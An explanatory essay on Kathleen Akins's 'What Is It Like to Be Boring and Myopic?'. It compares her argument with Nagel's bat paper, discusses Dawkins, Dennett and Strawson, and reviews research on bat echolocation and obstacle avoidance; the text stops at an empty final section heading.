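# Kathleen Akins's "What Is It Like to Be Boring and Myopic?" and Nagel's Bat

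## Nagel's claim about bats and the question Akins asked instead

*What Is It Like to Be Boring and Myopic?* is a 1993 essay by the philosopher Kathleen Akins about the minds of bats. She wrote it in reply to Thomas Nagel, who had used the bat nearly twenty years earlier to argue that the physical sciences' account of the mind leaves out what an experience is like for the creature that has it. Akins examined the research on how bats hunt by echolocation (finding things by emitting sounds and analysing the echoes) and asked how much of a bat's perspective a person could work out from it. She concluded that a person could work out a good deal, and that the bat may not have a point of view of the kind Nagel took for granted.

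### Nagel's argument

In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, Nagel (1974) disagreed with philosophers who hoped to explain the mind in physical terms by following earlier scientific successes, such as the discovery that water is H2O or that genes are DNA. He thought these examples would not help because none of them involved consciousness.

Nagel began by defining an organism as conscious if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism, *for the organism*. He called this the subjective character of experience. He also pointed out that the English phrase can mislead. "What is it like to be a bat?" sounds like a question about what being a bat resembles, but he meant how things are for the bat.

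Nagel argued that the usual theories do not capture subjective character. Suppose a theorist defines pain by its typical causes and the behaviour it leads to. That definition would also fit a robot that behaved just like a person but experienced nothing. Nagel did not insist that such a robot could exist; perhaps anything complex enough to behave like a person would have experiences. But analysing the concept of experience could not alone establish that, so the definition would still omit the feature that needed explaining.

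Nagel next claimed that to grasp what an experience is like, one has to take up, at least roughly, the point of view of a creature that has it. This claim is more about kinds of creature than about privacy, because a point of view in Nagel's sense is a type that many individuals share. One person can correctly say what another's experience is like because the two are similar enough for the first to adopt the second's point of view, and this becomes harder as they become less alike.

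Unlike facts about experience, physical facts can be understood by creatures with very different senses. Nagel's example is a Martian scientist with no understanding of vision, who will never have our concept of a rainbow but can understand rainbows as physical phenomena, because a rainbow is something outside the observer that people happen to pick out by sight. Science becomes more objective by moving away from how things appear to one kind of observer. A physicist studying rainbows can treat their look as an effect on human minds and set it aside. Someone who wants to explain experience can't do the same, because those effects are what he has to explain. Existing physical accounts therefore leave out subjective character, and Nagel found no existing concept of reduction that would include it. He left open that somebody might one day devise a new kind of theory for the purpose.

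The bat is only an illustration. In the preface to a reissue of *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, Nagel (2024) called it "just a subsidiary step in the argument". He wanted an animal close enough to us that readers would not doubt it had experience, but strange enough that they could not imagine that experience. He feared that with wasps or flounders, readers would start to doubt there was any experience at all. Bats are mammals, but most perceive the world mainly by sonar, and Nagel saw no reason to think that sonar is subjectively like anything a human can experience. A reader can try to imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in the mouth at dusk and hanging upside down in an attic all day. At best this tells the reader what it would be like for a human to behave as a bat does, but Nagel was asking what it is like for a bat to be a bat.

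### What Nagel assumed and what he granted

Nagel offered almost no argument that bats have experience. He wrote that he assumed we all believe it, and that there is no more doubt about bats than about mice, pigeons or whales.

Nagel warned against dismissing as meaningless the claim that bats have experiences "fully comparable in richness of detail to our own", but he did not argue that their experiences are rich. In support of his warning, he imagined Martians who cannot conceive of human experience and conclude that there is nothing precise it is like to be human. We know they would be wrong. The comparison shows that failing to conceive of an experience is not evidence against its existence. But that failure is not evidence for its existence either, so the comparison leaves open how detailed a bat's experience is.

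Nagel also made an assumption about sonar. He wrote that the bat's brain correlates outgoing shrieks with returning echoes, which lets the bat discriminate distance, size, shape, motion and texture about as well as we do by vision. A biologist is better placed to correct him on this than on any other part of the essay.

Nagel conceded that we can form a "schematic conception" of bat experience. We can describe sonar as a form of three-dimensional forward perception, and we believe that bats feel some versions of pain, fear, hunger and lust. But he thought we cannot conceive of the specific character of these experiences. In a footnote, he added that blind people can detect nearby objects by clicking with the mouth or tapping a cane, and that someone who knew what that was like could perhaps imagine roughly what the bat's much finer sonar is like. He held that understanding another creature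 comes in degrees and is only partial even between two people.

The footnote is in tension with his statement in the main text that bat sonar does not resemble any sense we possess. Schwitzgebel and Gordon, in *Human Echolocation*, open their chapter with that statement, then ask the reader to hold the book up, read a sentence aloud and listen for where the book is. If ordinary sighted people can do this even a little, bats differ from us in this respect by degree.

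In the same footnote, Nagel said that his point was about what it takes to have any idea of the bat's experience, not about knowledge. A person has to adopt the bat's point of view, and someone who can do this only roughly will have only a rough idea. Fifty years later, in the preface, he referred less carefully to "something we didn't and couldn't know about the bat's experience". He also complained there that people misread him as placing consciousness beyond science. He had wanted science to expand, and near the end of the 1974 essay he proposed an "objective phenomenology" that would describe experience, at least in part, to beings who could never have it, without relying on empathy or imagination.

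### Akins's essay

Akins's project looks much like a start on that proposal, and Salzani (2022), in *Looking at Bats*, places it in that line of work, though he dislikes the result. Her essay appeared on pages 124 to 160 of *Dennett and His Critics*, Bo Dahlbom's 1993 edited volume on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, her mentor. It has since become a teaching text. Weisberg and Rosenthal (2022) reprint it directly after Nagel's paper in *Consciousness*, a reader for students. In their summary, Akins shows that Nagel was too quick to declare the bat's experience unknowable. That criticism is fair to what Nagel says in the 2024 preface, but it doesn't quite apply to what he says in the footnote.

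Both adjectives in Akins's title describe the bat. It is boring because it hunts by repeating the same stereotyped sequence of search, approach and catch. It is myopic because its sonar has a short range, at most about three metres for most bats. Akins also called these bats' eyesight "somewhat myopic". A few pages later she partly withdrew "boring", granting that bats "are not genuinely boring", since they adapt their signals and behaviour to the situation.

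Salzani hears contempt in this vocabulary and in Akins's remark, which she ends with an exclamation mark, that a bat's brain is the size of an aspirin tablet. Whether or not he is right about the tone, he has a good point that her description doesn't fit all bats. Akins's bat is a small insect-eater that hunts by echolocation, but bats also include large fruit-eating flying foxes, which have brains bigger than an aspirin tablet and do not echolocate.

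The essay opens with Akins in an anatomy examination. She and some thirty other students each sit in front of a preserved human brain stuck with pins and red flags, and she wonders how consciousness relates to the tissue on the table. This is Nagel's puzzle. Akins chooses to "set aside the puzzlement" and ask what we can learn from science about the bat's perspective. In *Strong Neurophilosophy and the Matter of Bat Consciousness*, the most detailed critique of her essay, Allen-Hermanson takes this as an admission that she has no reply to Nagel and would rather change the subject.

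Akins changes the subject, but her question bears on Nagel's. Nagel asked whether a physical theory could ever capture subjective character. Akins asked what the physiology and behaviour of one kind of animal reveal about how the world is for that animal, and researchers can make progress on this without settling Nagel's question. If their work suggested that bats have no perspective to capture, Nagel would have picked a poor example, though he could make the same argument about a different animal.

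Like Akins, Donald Griffin found Nagel's standard too high. Griffin, the zoologist who named echolocation and, with Robert Galambos, discovered it in bats, had long conversations with Nagel about animal consciousness in 1973 and 1974. He came away persuaded that the subject was important and neglected. But he later accused Nagel of "paralytic perfectionism", meaning that scientists who wait for complete certainty about an animal's experience will never investigate it, and will miss the partial understanding they could have had.

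### Two ways from physiology to experience

To get from facts about a nervous system to statements about experience, Akins used two kinds of inference.

Akins described what she called a negative constraint, which starts from something an animal cannot detect. Monkeys do not detect infrared light, so differences in infrared do not affect a monkey's visual experience, whatever that experience is like. We can know this by examining the monkey's sensory equipment, without taking up its point of view. By the same reasoning, if a bat's sonar brings back nothing from beyond three metres, the bat has no sonar experience of a tree thirty metres away.

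A positive characterization starts from a discrimination the animal *can* make. Allen-Hermanson gives the example of an animal that can tell red from green, which suggests a corresponding difference in its colour experience.

The second inference is the weaker one. Some people with damage to the visual areas of the brain can guess with high accuracy what is in a region where they consciously see nothing. This condition, called blindsight, means that a creature can discriminate between two things without experiencing any difference. So a positive characterization works only if we already assume that the animal is conscious in that particular respect. Salzani objects that Akins looks for what the bat lacks. Akins does rely heavily on negative constraints, but she has some reason to, because they don't require this assumption.

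Neither tool reveals how a sensation feels. One can learn that an animal's experience of red differs from its experience of green and still have no idea how either feels. Akins took up that worry in a companion essay, *A bat without qualities?* (1993), which considers the intuition that science might show the structure of an experience but miss its "tone or shading".

Allen-Hermanson finds the two tools too uncontroversial to threaten Nagel's claim. Even a dualist, who holds that the mind is not physical, agrees that one needs eyes to see. That seems right about the tools themselves, since they mostly fill in the schematic conception that Nagel had already allowed. But Akins used them to reach controversial conclusions. She argued that the bat's sonar probably does not provide representations of objects, meaning internal states that stand for objects and can guide behaviour accordingly. She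 thought that without a world of objects, it makes little sense to credit the bat with a point of view.

### The picture she opposed

Most people who try to imagine a bat's experience probably imagine a kind of seeing with sound. Akins called this the "intuitive view". Griffin had proposed in the 1950s that listening takes the place of seeing in bats, and Dawkins turned the idea into an argument in "Good Design", the second chapter of *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986).

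Dawkins suggested that when we see, we are aware of an elaborate model that the brain constructs from incoming information. The model leaves out the physics of light. We cannot tell from the sensations of red and blue, for example, that red light has a longer wavelength, so we have to look it up. Similarly, a bat presumably does not think about the delay of an echo when it perceives an insect. Shouting in a cave and timing the echo would therefore be a grossly misleading way to find out what it is like to be a bat.

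Light and sound both reach the brain as the same kind of nerve impulse. Dawkins reasoned that seeing and hearing must feel so different to us because the brain builds different kinds of model for them, suited to different uses. But bats use sound as we use sight, to keep track of objects in three-dimensional space. He concluded that they need the same kind of model as we do and, since the form of an experience depends on the model, that they "see" in much the same way as we do.

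A little brown bat on a routine flight emits about 10 pulses a second, and Dawkins compared its picture of the world to a dance floor under a strobe light, where the dancers appear as a series of frozen poses. As the bat closes in on an insect, the rate rises to as high as 200 a second. Judging by pulse rate alone, he thought, the bat's image might then be at least as detailed and continuous as ours. He also suggested that bats might use the sensations we call colours to represent textures, so that a female bat perceiving a male could have the same sensation Dawkins has when he looks at a flamingo.

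Dawkins called all this a conjecture. In the same chapter he described the bat as a machine that homes in on insects the way an "unconscious guided missile" homes in on an aeroplane. He meant only that a bat can use sonar without understanding the theory of it, but the comparison fits Akins's view of the bat better than his own, because a missile can follow its target without a model of the sky.

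Nagel and Dawkins disagree about whether we can imagine a bat's experience, but they agree that the bat's sonar lets it perceive objects laid out in space, in detail comparable to that of sight. Dawkins's argument depends on this claim, because if a bat can catch moths without a model of objects in space, we can't infer anything about its experience from the fact that our own vision relies on one. Akins examined the bat's hunting behaviour and auditory cortex to find out whether it needs such a model.

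## How Akins argues from the bat's sonar to a missing point of view

To catch a moth in the dark, a bat has to steer towards it and scoop it up at the right moment. To do this, it needs to know the moth's direction, its distance and how fast the gap between them is closing. The bat can get each of these from an echo by a fairly simple measurement. Akins's argument depends on the idea that the bat may need little other information.

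### What a bat can measure from an echo

The delay between a call and its echo gives the distance to the target. Sound travels out and back at about 343 metres per second, so the echo from a moth one metre away returns after about 5.8 milliseconds. At three metres, the limit Akins gave for most bats, the delay is about 17.5 milliseconds. In lecture slides on bat echolocation, the Weizmann Institute (2009) puts the smallest time difference bats can resolve at 400 nanoseconds or less, which corresponds to less than a tenth of a millimetre of distance.

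The pitch of the echo shows how fast the bat is closing on an object. A bat flying forwards bunches up the sound waves it sends out ahead of it, then meets the returning waves faster than it would if hovering. Both effects raise the pitch. This is the Doppler shift, and for a bat it is about 2vf/c, where v is the closing speed, f is the frequency of the call and c is the speed of sound. At 5 metres per second, a 61 kilohertz call comes back about 1.8 kilohertz higher. According to the Weizmann slides, bats have a frequency resolution of 0.1 per cent, or about 61 hertz at this pitch, which is enough to detect a change in closing speed of less than 0.2 metres per second.

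A bat can also locate an echo horizontally to within one or two degrees by comparing the sound at its two ears. The echo's loudness indicates the angle the target subtends, which is how large it appears from the bat's position. A nearby gnat and a more distant moth can subtend the same angle, so the bat needs both loudness and distance to determine the target's actual size.

Not every bat makes all these measurements. Some species hold a steady note for much of each call, and as they fly faster they lower the note so that the echo still falls in the narrow band they hear best. Others, including the little brown bat, make short calls that sweep rapidly down in pitch. Kloepper, Tuninetti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Stereotyped active sensing in fast-diving echolocating bats* that these sweeping calls tolerate Doppler shifts, and that the bats do not adjust for them the way steady-note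 bats do. The team recorded free-tailed bats, which use sweeping calls, diving towards their roost at an average of about 16 metres per second, and found that the echoes came back about 3 kilohertz higher on average. For these bats, a large shift is mainly a nuisance because it can make their estimate of distance less accurate.

### How the calls change during a hunt

While a bat is searching for food, its calls are relatively long and far apart. A cruising insect-eater makes about one call every 50 milliseconds, according to a McGraw Hill textbook, though free-tailed bats may leave 250 milliseconds between calls. At this stage, the bat mostly needs to find out whether there is anything worth chasing.

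Once the bat detects an insect and begins its approach, its calls become shorter and more frequent. They have to become shorter because the bat has trouble hearing an echo that arrives while it is still calling. A 9-millisecond call overlaps with the echo from anything nearer than about a metre and a half. At 30 centimetres, the call has to last less than about 1.7 milliseconds. The calls also sweep across a wider range of pitches, which helps the bat work out where the target is and what kind of thing it is.

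In the last, or terminal, phase, the calls run together into a buzz. At 200 calls a second, the bat leaves only 5 milliseconds between them, so an echo from anything more than about 86 centimetres away arrives after the next call has gone out. The bat gets rapid updates about the insect in front of it but has a harder time following anything further away. Then it scoops up the insect with a wing or with the webbing of its hind legs. The sequence from detection to capture takes about half a second.

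Akins took this sequence as evidence that the bat collects only what it needs for its next movement. She wrote that information the bat no longer needs at the end of a stage "is simply 'dropped'" (p. 150, quoted in *Strong Neurophilosophy and the Matter of Bat Consciousness*), and that by the terminal phase the bat "has very precise information about the target range, but probably little else" (p. 151). She contrasted this with the "massive integration" of information in human vision. She saw no reason for evolution to have given the bat the means to save earlier measurements and combine them into a stable picture, since a bat about to catch a moth has no obvious use for what it measured half a second before.

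Other research supports her view that the hunt is partly a fixed routine. Kloepper and colleagues report that the final buzz often continues after the bat has missed the insect or an experimenter has taken it away, and that the calls come faster than the bat could react to each echo. This is good evidence that the bat doesn't steer the last moments of a hunt echo by echo. It is weaker evidence about what the bat had registered before the buzz began, since a tennis player who has been watching the ball will also finish a stroke if it suddenly vanishes.

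### The specialised areas of the auditory cortex

Akins also relied on physiologists' recordings from single neurons in bats. Much of this work came from Nobuo Suga and his colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis, who studied the auditory cortex of the mustached bat from the 1970s onwards. They found that the cortex has separate areas for different measurements.

In one area, a neuron responds only weakly to a call or an echo alone, but fires strongly when an echo follows a call after a particular delay. Neurons further along the area respond best to longer delays, so together they form a scale of distance. The delays range from about 0.4 to 18 milliseconds, corresponding to distances of about 7 centimetres to just over 3 metres, which fits the range Akins gave for the bat's sonar.

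Neurons in a second area compare the pitch of the call with that of the echo, which gives the closing speed. A third and unusually large area covers a very narrow band of frequencies around 61 kilohertz, where the mustached bat's echoes normally arrive. Neurons there respond to particular combinations of pitch and loudness, and can detect the angle a target subtends and the slight ripple in pitch from an insect's beating wings.

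Akins's critics disagree about which bat she was describing. Allen-Hermanson says that she focused on the little brown bat, while Salzani says that her conclusions come from the mustached bat. At least her description of how bats measure closing speed must come from the mustached bat, because this depends on a long steady note that little brown bats don't produce. Researchers have found neurons tuned to echo delay in little brown bats too, so an instrument panel for that species would still include distance. Mixing the species doesn't undermine Akins's reasoning, since a bat with fewer instruments would, if anything, suit it better, but it does mean that the full panel doesn't describe bats in general.

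Akins was interested in how selective these neurons are. She wrote that they "respond only to particular aspects of a complex stimulus" (p. 149). A neuron that fires for any echo arriving 5.8 milliseconds after the call signals that something is a metre away, whether it is a moth or a leaf.

### The wing-flapper

To show what a bat could do with measurements like these, Akins asks the reader to imagine being a tiny pilot, the "wing-flapper," in the bat's frontal cortex. The wing-flapper works the controls that move the bat, guided only by a panel of instruments. These instruments correspond to real areas of the auditory cortex and show, among other things, the target's distance and direction, how suitable it is as food, and the bat's own speed. Using them, the wing-flapper can fly the bat around and catch insects.

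In his reply to Akins, *Back from the Drawing Board*, Dennett (1993) points out that the wing-flapper doesn't need to know that it is flying an insect-eating mammal, or that it is flying anything. It could do its job by learning which lever to pull when a needle moves.

Akins, who did not think that bats contain anything like a wing-flapper, argued that its job is easy enough for a mechanism to take over. If the direction dial points left, the mechanism banks left. It can time the catch by dividing distance by closing speed. A moth one metre away, with the gap closing at 5 metres per second, is a fifth of a second from contact. Akins's own example, on page 149, is a rule that produces a sharp upward turn whenever a large object looms ahead. Each of these is a control loop, a mechanism that turns a measurement into a movement without a model of the surroundings. On page 148, she wrote that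 the story makes vivid how short the route from an echo to a wing movement might be.

The free-tailed bats recorded by Kloepper and colleagues show how far a simple rule can go. The team filmed 26 of them diving towards a canyon roost in New Mexico and looked for a formula that would predict the length of each call. With lengths in milliseconds and heights in metres, the best one was:

length of call = 1.06 + 0.71 × (length of previous call) + 0.19 × (height at previous call) + 0.46 × (change in height since then)

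As the bats came down, their calls shortened in a regular pattern that a mechanism could produce with very little information. The bats also did not change the curve or steepness of their flight when an echo came back from the ground. This is close to the kind of animal Akins described. But the researchers concluded that the bats probably also rely on eyesight and a learned map of the area, because they could travel as much as six metres between echoes. An animal's behaviour can therefore fit a simple formula even when the animal uses much information that the formula leaves out.

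The wing-flapper story likewise shows only that a bat *could* hunt by control loops. To argue that bats probably do, Akins appealed to economy, writing that "there is no need to attribute to the bat any intermediary processing steps". Salzani recognises this as Morgan's Canon, a nineteenth-century rule against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process when a lower one would do. The rule is a sensible default when nothing else is known about the animal, but it carries less weight once there is independent evidence for the higher process. It also applies only to the behaviour that the simpler explanation covers, which here is catching insects.

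Akins also warned against mistaking the wing-flapper's perspective for the bat's. She said she could have told the same kind of story about another area of the cortex, where different information is available, and that it would have described another "perceptual world". If many such partial stories can be told about the brain, anyone looking for the bat's own point of view among them has to explain what would make one of them the bat's.

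### When a measurement becomes an object

Akins allowed the bat "rudimentary information coding" (p. 150) but doubted that the bat represents *objects*. A neuron that fires when a target is a metre away, and so helps the bat steer, for example, represents distance in an ordinary sense. The wing-flapper's panel shows a distance, a direction and a speed, and the pilot can act on all three without having the idea of a moth.

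To explain what is missing, Akins drew on the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who had examined in *Individuals* (1959) what it takes to think of a world of objective particulars. These are individual things that exist apart from the perceiver and are still the same things when the perceiver meets them again. According to Allen-Hermanson, Akins uses Strawson in note 22 of her essay to set two conditions that a creature has to meet.

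It must first be able to distinguish itself from the world, for example by telling its own movement from the moth's. The Doppler shift alone does not separate the two movements. A closing speed of 5 metres per second could mean that the bat is flying at 5 towards a motionless moth, or at 3 towards a moth approaching at 2. The wing-flapper also has a dial for the bat's own speed, so it could subtract that speed from the closing speed. But a machine can subtract without any notion of itself, and Strawson was interested in creatures that have such a notion.

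The creature must also re-identify things. It has to stay aware of a particular moth while it cannot perceive that moth, and it has to grasp the difference between meeting the same moth again and meeting another exactly like it.

Dennett illustrates this with water and sand. He never tracks the individual water molecules he drinks, so he cannot lose track of them. He can follow a particular grain of sand if it gets into his shoe, but on a beach he does not normally wonder which grain is which. A bat might treat moths as we treat water. It would find some moth here and some more over there, without ever considering whether this was the one it had just been chasing. Dennett concludes that an animal with no use for the concept of a particular object could hardly have beliefs about objects.

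Strawson considered a creature that perceives the world only by hearing. He thought it would have difficulty conceiving of a thing that continues to exist unheard, because sounds alone provide no place for the thing to be. The creature would need a substitute for space, and he suggested a continuous background tone whose changing pitch could stand in for position. A bat is much better off because its echoes already carry information about distance and direction, which it could use to represent a moth as being in a particular place. Akins doubts whether the bat combines this information and retains the result.

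Strawson's conditions are hard to test on an animal. A bat that loses a moth and catches another a moment later will behave in much the same way whether it thinks the second moth is the first, knows that it isn't, or doesn't distinguish between the same moth and a different one. Researchers would therefore find it hard to show that a bat meets the conditions, but Akins also can't infer from an ordinary hunt that it doesn't.

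### Three claims of increasing strength

People who discuss the essay often run together three claims that Akins treated quite differently.

The weakest premise in Akins's argument is that the bat's sonar does not represent objects, and it is the one she came closest to asserting outright. On page 147, she wrote that "in all likelihood" the bat does not use its sonar to construct representations of the things around it, and that its sonar experience is probably neither "imagistic" nor an experience of a world of objects and properties. James Simmons, a neuroscientist at Brown University who has studied echolocation since graduate school, supports the claim that the experience is not imagistic. He thinks that bats do not turn calls and echoes entirely into picture-like displays in the brain, and that the timing of the neural responses itself shapes what they perceive. But he also says that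 bats sense the surrounding scene, so he does not support her claim that they don't experience a world of objects. A creature could represent objects without picturing them, much as a person can tell by ear that a particular car has pulled up outside.

Akins was more cautious about her next claim, writing that "it seems plausible that the bat may not have a point of view". She reasoned on page 151 that if the bat's sonar presents no objects, the bat has nothing to perceive "in a certain bat-like way", and talk of its point of view makes little sense. She explained on page 155 that by lacking a point of view she meant lacking certain representational capacities, namely "a conception of the world as objective particulars".

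The strongest claim is that there is nothing it is like to be a bat. Allen-Hermanson and Salzani both read Akins as arguing toward this claim, and Dennett drew the same conclusion, but only as a possibility. However, the conclusions they quote from her go no further than the second claim. She wrote that the bat's sonar experience is probably not an experience of objects, which still treats it as an experience.

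Her readers' mistake is partly understandable, because Nagel tied subjective character to having a point of view, and anyone who uses his terms will think that a creature without a point of view has no subjective character either. But Nagel never required a point of view to include a conception of objective particulars. In Akins's sense of the term, a creature could lack a point of view and still feel hunger or pain. Getting from her second claim to the third requires a theory of consciousness on which experience depends on representing objects. Allen-Hermanson supplies one for her: a creature is conscious of whatever it represents in a form that is widely available to its reasoning, planning and action. He finds this theory plausible, but he also reports Griffin's difficult example of a sneeze, which is as automatic as anything a bat does and which people certainly feel.

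The step from the first claim to the second also has a gap, because bats have other senses. A bat whose sonar presented no objects might still see them, or might combine what it sees with what it hears. Akins knew this. She accepted in one note that vision and sonar probably work together in bats, and in note 24 she listed "outstanding questions" about what else bats do and whether they know of permanent objects and structures. She mentioned there that bats live in complex caves, keep permanent roosts, return to preferred hunting places, and can find their own young in a crowded communal roost.

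Even the bat's hunt is less rigid than Akins's title suggests. On page 137, where she partly took back the word "boring", she wrote that the bat does not have to restart its whole routine when a moth dodges at the last moment. It may keep buzzing or return to the calls of the approach phase.

The concession about the young is the most awkward of these for Akins. A mother bat that leaves her pup, feeds elsewhere and returns to the same pup among many others appears to meet Strawson's second condition. But the mother may only be looking for a remembered smell or cry, in which case any pup that had it would do. Evidence about how bats catch moths can't show which explanation is right.

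## Whether bats represent objects: objections and later experiments

Allen-Hermanson is willing to judge bats by Strawson's two conditions and thinks bats meet both. In *Strong Neurophilosophy and the Matter of Bat Consciousness*, he argues that Akins relied too much on the bat's neurons and hunting routine and too little on how bats use their eyes. Several of the most relevant experiments were done after both essays, and their results don't all support the same side.

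### Neurons, moths and memory

Akins relied on the narrow tuning of the bat's cortical neurons. Allen-Hermanson replies that human brains contain neurons tuned just as narrowly. Some cells in our visual system respond to edges or to lines at a particular angle, and many in our auditory cortex respond only to simple features of a sound, such as its pitch or loudness. We still see chairs and hear voices, because later stages of processing combine these simple signals. So we can infer little about what the whole brain represents from narrow tuning in one area. This seems right, but it only removes a reason to doubt that bats represent objects, and doesn't show that their brains combine the signals as ours do.

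He also doubts that the bat discards its earlier measurements. Mammals generally have short-term memory, so bats would have had to lose it as they evolved, and there is little to remember in a hunt that lasts half a second.

Allen-Hermanson also uses Akins's concession that a bat may step back to the approach phase when its moth dodges. He contrasts this with Dennett's example of snakes, which have to restart the whole hunt if their prey escapes, and infers that the bat remembers what it is chasing and can even re-identify a moth that has briefly fluttered out of "view". Neither inference is secure, because a moth that has just slipped past is often still close enough to return echoes. A mechanism without any memory would do the same if it set the bat's calls by the distance of the nearest target.

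His survey includes better evidence from bats flying along a familiar corridor. When experimenters put an obstacle in the way, the bats changed their flight and their calls, then gradually went back to normal while the obstacle stayed in place. To respond differently to a new obstacle than to one they are used to, the bats must keep some record of the place. But that record could be of how the place sounds rather than what is in it.

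### What bats can see

Even if the bat's sonar presents no objects, the bat might still see them. Akins allowed for this possibility, but Allen-Hermanson gives a much fuller account of how well bats see.

Little brown bats can detect moving stripes corresponding to objects about 4 millimetres wide. When an experimenter partially deafened some of them, they used sight to avoid strings 2 millimetres thick while flying in dim light. Early tests repeatedly suggested that bats saw badly, but ordinary room lighting may have dazzled them. In dim light, some species did much better than people.

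These figures measure how sharp a bat's eyesight is, not whether it perceives objects. The stripe test relies on a reflex, also found in flies, that makes an animal turn to follow a moving pattern. Likewise, a bat might steer away from a string without taking it to be a lasting object. Other results are more informative. Some echolocating bats have learned to tell circles from rectangles by sight, and field studies suggest that wild bats find their way home using clumps of trees, bushes, fences and small rock formations.

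Earlier homing experiments had found that blinded bats got home about as well as sighted ones. James Layne, who studied homing in the 1960s, saw a disoriented, blindfolded bat join a sighted one and follow it until both were out of view. The blinded bats in the earlier experiments may also have followed sighted bats home.

To stress how much bats need their eyes, Allen-Hermanson says that sonar works over no more than a few dozen centimetres. That figure is too low. *Adaptive echolocation behavior of bats and toothed whales in dynamic soundscapes* (Moss, Torres Ortiz and Wahlberg, 2023) puts the range at which bats detect insects at a few metres, much as Akins did. But Allen-Hermanson's argument doesn't need the lower figure, since a bat would need its eyes to find a distant line of trees on either estimate.

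The evidence on eyesight weakens the claim that the bat may have no point of view, but it is irrelevant to whether sonar represents objects. Allen-Hermanson accepts that a bat could in principle be conscious of what it sees but not of what it hears by sonar, much as in blindsight, though he doubts that bats are like this.

### Whether human sight is the right standard

Akins described sonar largely by contrasting it with human vision. She wrote that what the bat hears is probably "not even what we see, minus little bits and pieces". One could object that she made human sight the test of whether an animal perceives objects, so that sonar might fail the test simply because it differs from sight.

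The contrast was fair as a reply to Dawkins, but sonar could be quite unlike sight and still represent objects. *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Evidence Accumulation in Human Click-Based Echolocation* (2026) shows that blind people who are expert at echolocating with mouth clicks locate echoes more accurately as they hear more clicks, and that their brain activity changes steadily in parallel with this improvement. So a mammal's brain can combine separate echoes into a stable estimate of where something is, without help from the eyes. But these people already know from touch and conversation that the world contains lasting objects, and the experiment can't show whether a bat could learn this from echoes.

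The objection also doesn't apply to Akins's use of Strawson, because his conditions don't mention sight, and a creature could meet them by touch or smell. If her standard is too human, the more likely reason is that Strawson worked out his conditions by reflecting on how people think. Allen-Hermanson finds it odd that a philosopher who wanted to learn from neuroscience relied here on a theory that doesn't draw on it.

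### Steering without a model

Many biologists assume that a bat needs a lot of information about its surroundings just to avoid collisions. *Scene analysis in the natural environment* (2014), for example, states that the fast flight of bats requires "a detailed representation of the natural scene". In *Sensorimotor Model of Obstacle Avoidance in Echolocating Bats*, Vanderelst, Holderied and Peremans (2015) tested whether a bat could avoid obstacles without one. Their simulated horseshoe bat calls ten times a second and uses only the first millisecond of the returning echoes.

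The simulated bat turns towards whichever ear receives the weaker echoes. Horseshoe bats point one ear up and the other down, then swap them over, so the simulated bat also climbs if the ear with the weaker echoes is pointing up, and dives if it is pointing down. The delay of the first echo sets its speed. It flies at 6 metres per second when the nearest obstacle is at least 5 metres away, and slows steadily to 0.3 as the distance shrinks to nothing. It also turns more sharply when it flies slowly. At speed v, in metres per second, the rate is:

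turning rate in degrees per second = 665 − 116 × v

When the formula gives a negative number, the bat keeps flying straight. The program uses only the echoes of the latest call and builds no model of the surroundings.

The researchers tested this bat in grids of wires 15 centimetres apart, in random clouds of reflectors and in laser scans of two real bat habitats (a fir forest and a forest path). It hit some obstacles, but many fewer than simulated bats that turned at random. When the researchers fixed its ears level, it still avoided vertical wires but hit horizontal ones about as often as chance would predict. Live horseshoe bats with immobilised ears also have trouble with horizontal wires but not vertical ones. Bou Mansour, Koreman and colleagues (2019), in *Avoidance of non-localizable obstacles in echolocating bats*, later used much the same information to guide a robot.

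Vanderelst and colleagues also cite an early experiment by Hahn, whose bats avoided obstacles just as well after he removed their outer ears. Bats need intact outer ears to locate sounds accurately, so these bats were probably not working out the position of each obstacle. Hahn did not run his tests in the dark, but the bats can't have relied on sight alone, because they collided more often when he blocked their ear canals with plaster.

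These results give only limited support to Akins's claim that sonar doesn't represent objects. The researchers conclude that reconstructing the scene in three dimensions is "not a necessary condition" for avoiding obstacles. If a very simple mechanism can avoid trees, then a bat's success at avoiding them is no evidence that it represents them. But this doesn't show that the bat lacks such a representation. Someone who gets along a dark corridor by keeping a hand on the wall doesn't need a floor plan, but she may still know the building by heart. To learn more, researchers need to find tasks that the simple mechanism can't do, or cases where it and a live bat behave differently.

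### Live bats and simple cues

Some live bats seem to use a simple cue to control their speed. As a bat flies past a hedge, the Doppler shift of the echoes depends on how fast the leaves are going by. This is the acoustic counterpart of a roadside appearing to rush past a cyclist. For *Acoustic flow velocity manipulations affect the flight velocity of free-ranging pipistrelle bats*, Haron, Holderied and Windsor (2026) lined part of a woodland flight path in Bristol with 8,000 plastic leaves on moving belts. According to the University of Bristol's press release *Discovery of bats' remarkable navigation strategy revealed in new study*, they recorded 181 flights over three nights and analysed the 104 that covered the full test section.

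When the leaves moved towards the bats, making them seem to be flying faster than they were, the bats slowed down. When the leaves moved along with them, the bats sped up. These adjustments offset at most 28 per cent of the change in the bats' apparent speed. A bat that judged its speed only by echoes from the leaves should have offset the whole change. Perhaps the pipistrelles combined these echoes with other information, or perhaps they could tell from echoes off the ground and the real trees that little had changed.

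The finding also conflicts with an earlier one in *Echo acoustic flow affects flight in bats*, where bats flying through narrow passages adjusted their steering to the flow of echoes but did not slow down when the flow was stronger.

Bats also seem to steer by more than loudness. Warnecke, Macías and colleagues (2018), in *Echo interval and not echo intensity drives bat flight behavior*, flew big brown bats down a dark corridor with walls made of wooden poles. The gaps between poles were 12 centimetres on one side and 36 on the other, and the bats veered towards the sparser side. The denser side was also louder, but the bats still veered the same way when the researchers wrapped its poles in felt, which weakened their echoes by up to about 7 decibels.

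The researchers suspect that the bat registers the sparse poles, whose echoes arrive about 2 milliseconds apart, as separate events, while echoes from the closely spaced poles blend. If so, bats pick out individual things when the echoes allow it, whereas the simulated horseshoe bat never does. But the behavioural results come from only four bats, and hearing a pole's echo as a separate event falls short of understanding the pole as a lasting object.

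Live bats also differ from the simulated bat when they fly the same course repeatedly. In *Modulation of acoustic navigation behaviour by spatial learning in the echolocating bat*, horseshoe bats flew an obstacle course twelve times in a row. With hanging chains as obstacles, which let sound through, the bats' average top speed rose from 2.5 to 3.4 metres per second, and the faster bats took a straighter path. With solid acrylic boards, it rose only from 2.6 to 2.8, which could easily be chance. The simulated bat cannot learn from practice, so the live bats must have been storing something that it doesn't. They may have learned where the chains were, or only when to turn.

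### Following a target that disappears

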